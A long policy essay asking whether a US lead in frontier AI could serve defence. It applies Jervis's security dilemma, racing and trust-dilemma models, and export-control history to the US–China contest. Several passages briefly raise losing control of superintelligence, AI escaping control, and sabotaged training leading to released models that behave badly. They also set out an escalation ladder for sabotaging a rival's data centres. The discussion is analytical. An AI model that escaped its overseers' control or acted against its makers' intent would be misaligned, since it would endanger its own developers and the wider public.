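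Every new partner is another place from which the model could leak, so adding partners shortens D for each of them but may also shorten L for everyone. Anthropic had reached about 200 organizations by June, but thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will eventually need such tools. It tries to limit the risk of leaks by admitting only organizations that meet its security requirements, which tends to exclude the small water companies that most need help.

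### Do partial defenses add up?

The best reply is that the timing condition is too strict. It counts a defense that arrives a month late as worthless, but a late defense still shortens the period of danger. If D is 15 months and L is 6, users are exposed for 9 months, compared with 15 if attackers had gained the ability on the same day as the leader. Each month of lead removes a month of danger, even if the defense isn't ready in time.

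Defenders can also get a head start more than once. If the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect, defenders get a buffer each time, and some of their work in one buffer lasts into the next. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had named by November were memory errors, and rewriting old code in a language that prevents such errors removes many of them at once, including those nobody has found. Organizations also learn. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience", and if it grows, D should get shorter with each new ability. Anthropic hopes this will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

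This is a good argument in the case of software, as long as the buffers do not overlap. If each defense takes 15 months and a new dangerous ability appears every six months, defenders will on average be working on two or three defenses at once, often with the same few experts. The list of unpatched flaws in open-source projects was already growing in 2026 with only one program adding to it. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A longer lead doesn't fix this unless new abilities also arrive more slowly, or someone hires more people to do the repairs.

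The reply is weaker in biology, where harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the work done. Fixing a flaw at half the world's water companies leaves roughly half as many open to attack, but if only half the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the rest. A contagious pathogen also won't stay in the countries that failed to prepare. Stockpiled masks and clean indoor air are different because they reduce the spread wherever people use them. Neither needs a frontier model, and they are the biological defenses most likely to make a lead of a year or two useful.

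## Can a lead kept for defense be told apart from a military lead?

A rival cannot tell a defensive AI lead from a military one by counting chips or testing models, because the same chips and models serve both purposes. So it has to judge by what the leader says and does. American advocates often describe the US lead in military terms, US defense and intelligence agencies use frontier models, and the main essays arguing for a lead propose no limit that would show a rival it was only for defense.

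### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why countries that only want to be safe often frighten each other. Many of the things a state does to increase its own security "decrease the security of others". A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but countries rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

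Neither Britain nor Germany saw its own ships as the problem. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a stronger German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy left German trade and colonies vulnerable to attack.

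The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when an outsider can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Each condition can hold or not, which gives four cases. Jervis wrote long before frontier AI, so the last column is an attempt to apply his scheme to it.

| Who has the advantage | Can outsiders tell offense from defense? | What Jervis expects | His example | Possible AI counterpart |
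|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | Roughly, Europe before 1914 | Models that find flaws in software whose users patch slowly |
| Defender | No | Some fear, but each state gains more safety than its rival loses | Most of history | The same models, where owners patch quickly |
| Attacker | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Missile submarines that an enemy can easily find | Masks and DNA screening against engineered pathogens |
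| Defender | Yes | Doubly stable | Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find | Patches that users have already installed |

Offensive and defensive uses of a frontier model as a whole look alike. When Mythos Preview finds a software flaw, its user can fix the flaw or attack through it, and an outsider can see at most that someone is running the model. Which side has the advantage depends on how fast owners can patch. Firefox's developers can keep ahead of attackers, but open-source maintainers fell further behind every month in 2026. For much of the world's software, AI is therefore probably in the most dangerous of the four cases, where offense has the advantage and can't be told apart from defense.

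Nobody knows whether the next generation of models will favor attack or defense, and a mistaken belief about this can do as much damage as a real weakness. European leaders before 1914 thought attack had a big advantage. Jervis argues that they misunderstood the weapons of their time, and that both Germany and France could have made themselves secure with strong defenses.

Even a purely protective measure can frighten a rival if only one side has it. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other partly because each could destroy the other's cities. A country that could shield its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile silos, where the defenses protected the ability to strike back.

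Something similar could happen with software. Suppose the US secures its banks and power grids within two years while China's remain vulnerable. The US would only have fixed bugs, but it could then launch cyberattacks with much less fear of similar retaliation. Anthropic hopes for something close to this in its favorable scenario for 2028, where American security staff use the best models to deny the Chinese government "cyber footholds" in democratic networks. Americans have every right to keep intruders out, but a planner in Beijing would still see this as a loss.

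### Civilian or military?

Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. With AI, they also have to work out whether a technology is military at all. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), calls this dual-use distinguishability, or "how easily a state can differentiate between a technology's military and civilian applications". When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state can't prove that its work is civilian.

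Frontier models do badly on this test because their inputs are general-purpose and one model can switch from writing business software to planning logistics for an army. But Kot argues that the technology can't be the whole explanation, because the US worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Kot therefore adds two features of the country that owns the technology: how far private companies are subordinate to the state, and how closely civilian and military industry work together.

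The thesis tests this on a single case, US export controls on China. From the early 1950s until 1971, the US banned almost all trade with China, and officials assumed that anything sold to its civilian economy would end up helping its army. In the 1990s, after China had reformed its economy and the US had stopped supplying the Chinese army, the US tried to trade with civilian buyers only. Under a 1996 rule, the limit on the power of computers that could be imported without a license was more than three times as high for Chinese civilian buyers as for military ones.

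Then Xi Jinping promoted "military-civil fusion", a policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces, and Washington lost confidence that it could tell civilian buyers from military ones. The Entity List names foreign organizations that American firms may supply only under special restrictions. By Kot's count, the Chinese organizations on it for supporting the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, which made up about two-thirds of the Chinese additions. In October 2022 the US moved to countrywide controls. Two export control experts whom Kot quotes describe that rule as resting on the belief that China's ability to make advanced chips is a danger in itself, however the chips are used.

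The sequence fits Kot's theory but does not establish it. As Kot acknowledges, hostility toward China could have produced both the controls and the belief that Chinese firms are military. US policy in the 1980s supports this explanation. Washington wanted a stronger Chinese army to balance the Soviet Union, so it sold China dual-use technology and even some military equipment without much concern for who the buyers were. The count of listings is also approximate, since Kot used the AI model GPT-3.5 to sort the government's stated reasons and checked the doubtful cases by hand.

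Kot does not discuss how China sees the United States, which matters more for judging an American lead, but the same tests apply to that view too.

| Kot's test | What Washington sees in China | What Beijing can see in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy that joins civilian and military technology | Military-civil fusion | A 2024 White House memorandum on using AI, especially frontier models, for national security |
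| A military that adopts commercial technology | An army that buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic | A Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, for buying commercial technology, and AI companies increasingly willing to do defense work |
| A state that can direct private firms | "Golden shares", small stakes with special powers, in companies such as SenseTime | The June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models |

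Kot notes that since the late 1990s, Chinese strategists have treated the American defense industry as both a threat and a model. If Beijing applied Washington's 2022 standard, it would regard any large American lead in AI as military, whatever its stated purpose.

The two countries still differ. Chinese companies can challenge the US government in American courts, and the phone maker Xiaomi got off a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies in 2021 after suing. An American company can also refuse its own government, as Anthropic did in 2026, though it faced consequences for doing so.

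### What the US military does with frontier models

The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic had already built versions of Claude for defense and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency was reportedly among the users who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in the June 2026 shutdown.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could let an adversary tamper with military systems, and Anthropic sued.

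The dispute would give a Chinese official mixed evidence. It shows that an American AI company can refuse the military and take the matter to court. But it also shows that the government wanted no restrictions beyond the law, and neither of Anthropic's exceptions was meant to protect China. One covers only surveillance of Americans. The other, on autonomous weapons, rested mainly on the view that current models are too unreliable for them, which better models could change.

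Four months later Amodei drew the line in much the same place. He wrote that there is a legitimate case for fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, and gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. He wanted to ban the use of such weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans from private companies. These are good protections for American citizens, but they don't protect a foreign rival.

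### How the advocates' words read in Beijing

Jervis thought that official talk could itself create a threat. If either side in the Cold War believed that having more missiles would help it in a crisis, that belief would make it more likely to stand firm, and so the missiles would help. He also thought that other countries took their views on the question largely from the American debate, so American officials could reduce the danger by explaining, patiently and often, that extra missiles were useless once each side could retaliate.

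Amodei, who advocates a lead in AI, has tied it to military power. In his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, he wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". In June 2026 he imagined a country with 100 million AI geniuses and, as an illustration, assigned ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Of those 50 million, 40 million would be doing military or intelligence work.

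In the same essay, he applied his image of Marines facing medieval swordsmen even to a country three years behind. A month earlier, Anthropic had hoped for a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese reader who compares the two will see a plan to get most of the way to that kind of military advantage.

The May paper is milder, since in its favorable scenario America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. But much of its case against China could apply equally to the US. Anthropic warns that a government in control of a new model can put it into military use within weeks. It also warns that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system for breaking into American infrastructure. An American lab built it first, and US agencies were among the early users of its successors.

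Anthropic used Mythos Preview to repair software and did not release it to the public, which is about as defensive as a company's use of a model can be. Yet Anthropic reports that a Chinese cybersecurity analyst likened the model to an enemy's "fully automatic Gatling gun". One analyst's reaction is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but it shows that outsiders can see a defensive program as a threat.

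The paper also says that Anthropic respects the Chinese people, hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks on AI safety. These statements are presumably sincere, but they are easy to make, while the paper's proposals would deprive China of access to chips. Some of the military language may be meant for Washington, where people who want to beat China are easier to recruit for chip controls than people who want to protect water utilities from cyberattacks. The Chinese government can read the same language, however it was intended.

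Chip controls are ambiguous in the same way as the models. Kot suggests that governments also struggle to tell legitimate economic measures from predatory ones. Export controls can keep a country's own technology from leaking, or they can stunt another country's development. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic modernization, but a chip industry expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Supporters of the defensive-lead argument would find it harder to give Yellen's assurance, because they want the controls to slow all of China's frontier AI, including civilian work.

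### Three replies

Supporters can answer that deterrence is a form of defense, because a country that can punish an attack makes the attack less likely even if it never uses its weapons. Jervis agrees that some powerful weapons are defensive. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and of little use against the other side's submarines, so they were good mainly for retaliation. Each side could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond.

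But this kind of deterrence requires only the ability to retaliate, not an overwhelming advantage. Jervis warns that when a state becomes safe by being much stronger than everyone else, its security "provides a base from which it can exploit others". Anthropic's favorable scenario also goes beyond deterrence, because in it the lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade. An AI lead could even weaken deterrence. If it helped the US find China's missile submarines, China would lose part of its ability to retaliate and would have reason to shoot earlier in a crisis.

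A stronger reply is that it matters who holds the lead. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Democratic leaders answer to courts and voters. Amodei wants further checks, such as a legal panel or court that can switch off autonomous weapons, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. Anyone who has to choose between an American lead and a Chinese one has good reason to prefer the American one.

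This argument does little to reassure the Chinese government, which must be reassured if the lead is to avoid creating a security dilemma. Jervis expects ideological differences to make the dilemma worse, because the wider the gap in values between two states, the more each stands to lose if the other dominates. He adds that no government can bind its successors. Amodei himself doubts that AI will be safe in the hands of any one institution, and expects it to become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Chinese officials have more reason to worry about this than American citizens do.

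The remaining reply is that a Chinese lead would be worse, so the US should keep its own lead even if Beijing finds it threatening. American officials faced the same choice over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash program warned that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the US had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. They disagreed about how much harm would come from being second, as do people who want the largest possible lead in AI and those who would settle for less.

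Jervis argues more generally that a country can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but has to arm at the first ambiguous sign if one blow could destroy it. Good defenses make it safer to wait. If American networks were patched and hospitals stocked, it would be less dangerous for China to catch up, and the US would need a smaller lead. People who want a lead in order to build defenses should therefore want a smaller one as the defenses are completed, but so far they have asked for a larger one.

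Comparing an American lead with a Chinese lead can also leave out other outcomes. In a 1903 memo, the British army considered whether to build a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It worked out what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Amodei did consider a world in which both sides have powerful AI, and thought China would gain the upper hand. That is a reason to prefer an American lead, but a Chinese official who expects the worst from Washington can use the same reasoning to prefer a Chinese one.

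### What would make a defensive purpose believable?

A country can show that it wants only protection by giving up something that a country seeking domination would keep. Jervis's example is the American fleet's ability to hunt submarines. The US wanted this ability to protect shipping in a long European war, but it also threatened Soviet missile submarines. He thought the US might do well to give up some protection against an unlikely threat to reassure the Russians. But he noted that a navy has to study submarine hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe. Similarly, AI developers can't defend software without learning how to break into it.

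Several measures could play this role for AI.

**Sharing patches with China.** Some patches already reach China, because anyone there can download fixes to Linux and other open-source programs. Each fix also closes a vulnerability that American spies might have used. But the US would want those fixes for its own sake, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. The US would be more convincing if it scanned software used mainly by Chinese hospitals and utilities and gave the results to the companies that make it, because American agencies would lose opportunities to break in while American users gained almost nothing directly.

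One objection to telling Chinese companies about flaws in their products is that Chinese hackers might learn of a flaw before anyone had fixed it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report such flaws to the government within two days. The US could reduce the risk by sharing only flaws in products that nobody uses outside China. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its *2028* paper does not propose such sharing.

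The US could make a binding promise never to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or the systems that control nuclear weapons. As a small precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the agreement has no means of enforcement. Amodei's proposed limits on autonomous weapons apply mostly within the US, and where they apply abroad, they put the weapons under the oversight of American courts and commanders.

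A promise about how a lead will be used is hard to check. A military can run a model on classified computers and attack through a flaw nobody else has noticed, and the victim may never learn who did it. The promise would still have some value, because a leak or a traced attack would embarrass the government that broke it. But Beijing would be unwise to rely on it.

**Outside inspection.** Amodei wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and other dangers, and wants the government to be able to block a release. These tests would show what a model can do, but a rival needs to know what the American government does with it, and Amodei's plan for the coalition includes classified computing that no foreign inspector would see. Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data center much more easily than they could learn what the chips were doing, so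 inspection is better suited to checking a limit on the number of chips than a promise about how they will be used.

The defensive argument implies a limit on the size of the lead, though its supporters don't propose one. If defenders need nine months to protect the power grid and the government wants three months to spare, it needs a 12-month lead, and anything longer must be for another purpose. The US could publish the list of defenses it is waiting for and promise to loosen chip controls as utilities and hospitals complete them. Keeping that promise would be evidence that the US wasn't seeking dominance, since a government that was would break it. Jervis makes a similar point about arms. Where defense has the advantage, a peaceful state can often stay safe with fewer weapons than its rival, and having fewer shows that it isn't preparing to attack.

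A cap on the lead would be difficult to run. Estimates of the current lead differ by months, and a government can't take back chips it has sold if the next model is more dangerous than expected. Some biological defenses may take so long that a cap based on them would never limit the lead. These are reasons to set the cap generously and revise it, but they don't explain why nobody has named even a rough figure. US policy came closest with the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

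Advocates' main offer to China is membership of Amodei's coalition if the Chinese Communist Party gives up AI-powered repression. The party would probably regard that condition as a threat to its hold on power. The offer shows that the lead need not be permanent, but a defensive lead would also have to assure the present Chinese government that it could remain as it is and still be safe, and the offer does not provide that assurance.

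## Does seeking a lead speed up the race?

A wide lead gives the leader less reason to skip safety work, but trying to get one can frighten a rival into racing harder. The outcome depends mostly on how much the rival fears losing. China has put more money into domestic chipmaking since the US controls began, yet its published plans show little interest in being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The clearest added pressure to race has been in Washington, where officials and companies cite the race as a reason to regulate AI less.

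### Gap and enmity

Anthropic argues that labs release models without proper testing when they are about equally advanced, so a lead makes everyone more careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue instead that striving to be first weakens safety, because careful development is slower. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model that includes both effects.

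In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

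Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the follower stays back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result:

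leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.5 and still win. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.36 it gets from letting the leader win.

| Case | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
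| Wider gap, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Wider gap, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wider gap, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Widening the gap by half makes the leader safer only if enmity rises by less than half. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. For chip controls, the relevant enmity is therefore how bad an American victory looks to Beijing. Both the controls and the language that accompanies them affect this.

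The model also partly supports people who think chips decide the race. When capability counts for more relative to risk-taking, a team gains less by skimping on safety, and disaster is less likely. If compute matters as much as Anthropic believes, a Chinese lab could drop every precaution and still not catch up, so an American lab would have little reason to drop its own.

In the model, information about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and enmity of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67 percent if everybody knows every team's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind knows it has to hurry. Published estimates that China is six months behind might have that effect on American labs.

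Armstrong and colleagues simplify a great deal. Teams draw their capabilities at random, so no team can widen the gap by its own effort or by blocking another's chips. The gap and enmity are independent in their model, so the table's bottom rows, where both rise together, go beyond it. The race happens once, with no chance to pause or retaliate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes its assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every team, including those that took precautions. Enmity also can't go above 1, so the model leaves out a government that would prefer a shared catastrophe to its rival's victory. The numbers have no real-world units, and nobody can say whether American policy has raised Chinese enmity by a tenth or doubled it.

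### Holding a rival back or running faster

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding itself up. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that speeding up works poorly in AI because knowledge leaks, and a leader who proves that something can be done shows everyone else what to pursue, as OpenAI did with o1. If they are right, faster American development would mostly bring forward the date when both countries have dangerous capabilities, and defenders would gain little time.

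Some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on know-how that engineers can't learn from a published paper. These exceptions help the case for chip controls, since a lead in chips should last longer than a lead in algorithms. A lead in chips also doesn't require the leader to build its next model any sooner.

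Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a country as racing to AGI if it refuses to slow its own developers and also tries to slow its competitors. Chip controls alone meet only the second condition. Amodei's plan of late 2026 combines them with slower AI development at home, so it isn't a race by this definition. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which covers both conditions.

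### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also undermine it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed state, and that governments understand this, since otherwise nobody else would be racing. But a rival government that understands it will see an American project as a threat to its survival and try to steal the work or stop it. Successful theft would erase the American lead, and security good enough to prevent theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

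They see one other way to avoid a war, which is for China to think it might win the AI race. That requires a close race in which both sides put almost everything into speed, leaving no time for safety work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead as a safety buffer, because a lead large enough to provide that time would also alarm the rival.

Two other dangers follow from the same assumption. An AI that can beat every army must have improved very fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control it, and losing control would be a catastrophe for its owner too. If the owner does keep control, the few people who run the AI gain the same advantage over their own country's courts and voters. Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's proposal to "cash in" part of a lead on safety, because they think he assumed that China would not strike first and that Washington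 would care enough about safety to spend the time on it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs.

| Your payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the government does better by holding back whenever q is above 1/9, which is only about 11 percent.

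That low bar comes from Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs. If a government valued racing alone at 12, because it expected to win lasting dominance at small risk, racing would be its better choice whatever the rival did. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous victory would be. Racing looks better than restraint to people who expect superintelligence to be controllable, but not to those who expect it to escape control.

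*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which rivals race however large the disaster might be. In a simple version, the first country to deploy gains V if all goes well, and deployment by either country carries the same chance p of a disaster in which each loses D. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −pD. The difference is (1 − p)V, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

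But this assumes that the rival will deploy no matter what. If it would wait as long as the other side waits, restraint avoids the disaster and D matters again. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of 2026 work by Roussel and colleagues, takes the middle position that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US decision to build superintelligence depends on how likely China is to build it. Suppose the US thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build. If the chance that China goes ahead were 5 percent, the same government would hold back. A US policy that frightens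 China into a superintelligence project would therefore create the threat that justifies the policy.

This argument does not count against every effort to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and chip controls can be part of such a policy. The argument applies more directly to Amodei's hope in January 2025 that AI would help build better AI and so make a temporary lead permanent.

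### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They say superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", because a rival with vastly better AI could dominate them if the rival kept control of the system, or endanger them if it didn't. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

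Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project. It would start with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly damage the rival's training data or models, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. After that it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centers, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still do damage. So Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China could watch by satellite and attack before it was finished.

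They do support chip controls, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they reject selling chips to anyone who can pay. They warn against attempts at a monopoly, but they don't say how large a lead a country can have before its rival treats it as such an attempt. The lead Anthropic hopes for, two years and still growing, would be much closer to that point than the present gap of six or seven months.

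Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that sabotage would happen. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project. A missile strike on American data centers would mean war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they add that a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. And because nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, a government could act on a false alarm.

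Quiet sabotage is easier to imagine than bombing. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues note would help an attacker hide sabotage. A developer might then release a model that behaves badly without knowing it had been sabotaged. That would undo some of the safety work the lead was supposed to allow.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

Katzke and Futerman's example depends on the chance that China will build superintelligence if the US doesn't, so Chinese leaders' aims matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds little sign in official documents that they want to build it first. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for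 general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The state planning agency compares AI with the steam engine and electricity.

The government's actions look similar. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project of the American kind would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also think AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world, so they don't expect larger language models to be enough.

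Some evidence points the other way. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret project would also not appear in public plans, although Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

Supporters of chip controls can also answer that China is staying out of the race because it lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, the American analyst Lindsay Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If Ng is right,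 the controls have slowed the Chinese side of the race, and lifting them might start the competition that critics say doesn't exist.

Official Chinese caution is therefore weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears, and better evidence against the claim that America must hurry. A rival that is short of chips and mostly wants AI for its factories leaves the US more time to test its models than the phrase "whoever wins AI wins" implies. American rhetoric can still change Chinese views, however. When the White House released *Winning the Race*, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

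### The race to make chips

China has clearly responded to the controls by investing more in chipmaking. Its national chip fund began with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, then raised 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. Spending on AI also rose. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade.

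The controls can't explain all of this spending, since the chip fund had already grown by almost half before 2022, and Alibaba made its promise a month after DeepSeek's success, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. The spending figures are not enough to support the judgment in Phenomenal World (2025) that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

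Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is stronger evidence, because a government that only wanted more computing power would buy whatever chips it could get. In mid-2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, which the company denied. That August, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) forecast that China would ban such chips from government and defense purchasing and push harder to make everything at home, "from software to silicon". By January 2026 China was turning away the more powerful H200 as well.

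Building chip factories is a different kind of race, since it doesn't involve skipping safety tests and the factories will take years to matter. But China's push to build its own does show that Beijing now treats dependence on the US as a danger, which is roughly enmity in the model's sense. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

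### Who gains from the race story

American companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation and seek government funding before there were chip controls. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could make the US fall behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

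The most direct case is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In 2025, backers of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument, calling the ban important to the race with China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry.

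Officials also explicitly cite the race as a reason to accept more risk, which is the behavior that Armstrong and colleagues model. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering AI into military systems, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. President Trump revoked Biden's safety reporting rules on his first day back in office, and David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek.

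The companies that talk about the race want very different things from it.

| Who | What winning requires, in their view | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeping advanced chips from China | Weaker competition from cheap Chinese models |
| Nvidia | Selling American chips around the world | Revenue from China |
| OpenAI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Cheaper growth and training data |
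| Meta-funded campaign groups | Fewer state AI laws | Fewer obligations for Meta |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger military AI budget | Defense contracts |

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were lobbying for more. Individuals have profited too, including Aschenbrenner, who started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy, chip and data center companies that his argument favors.

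Chip sellers have a commercial interest in opposing export controls. Nvidia and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have both opposed tightening them. Phenomenal World suggests that American technology companies have earned what they can under the controls and now look abroad for growth. Nvidia's chips speed up AI development wherever they are used, so selling more of them to China would probably make the race faster, even if the sales made it friendlier.

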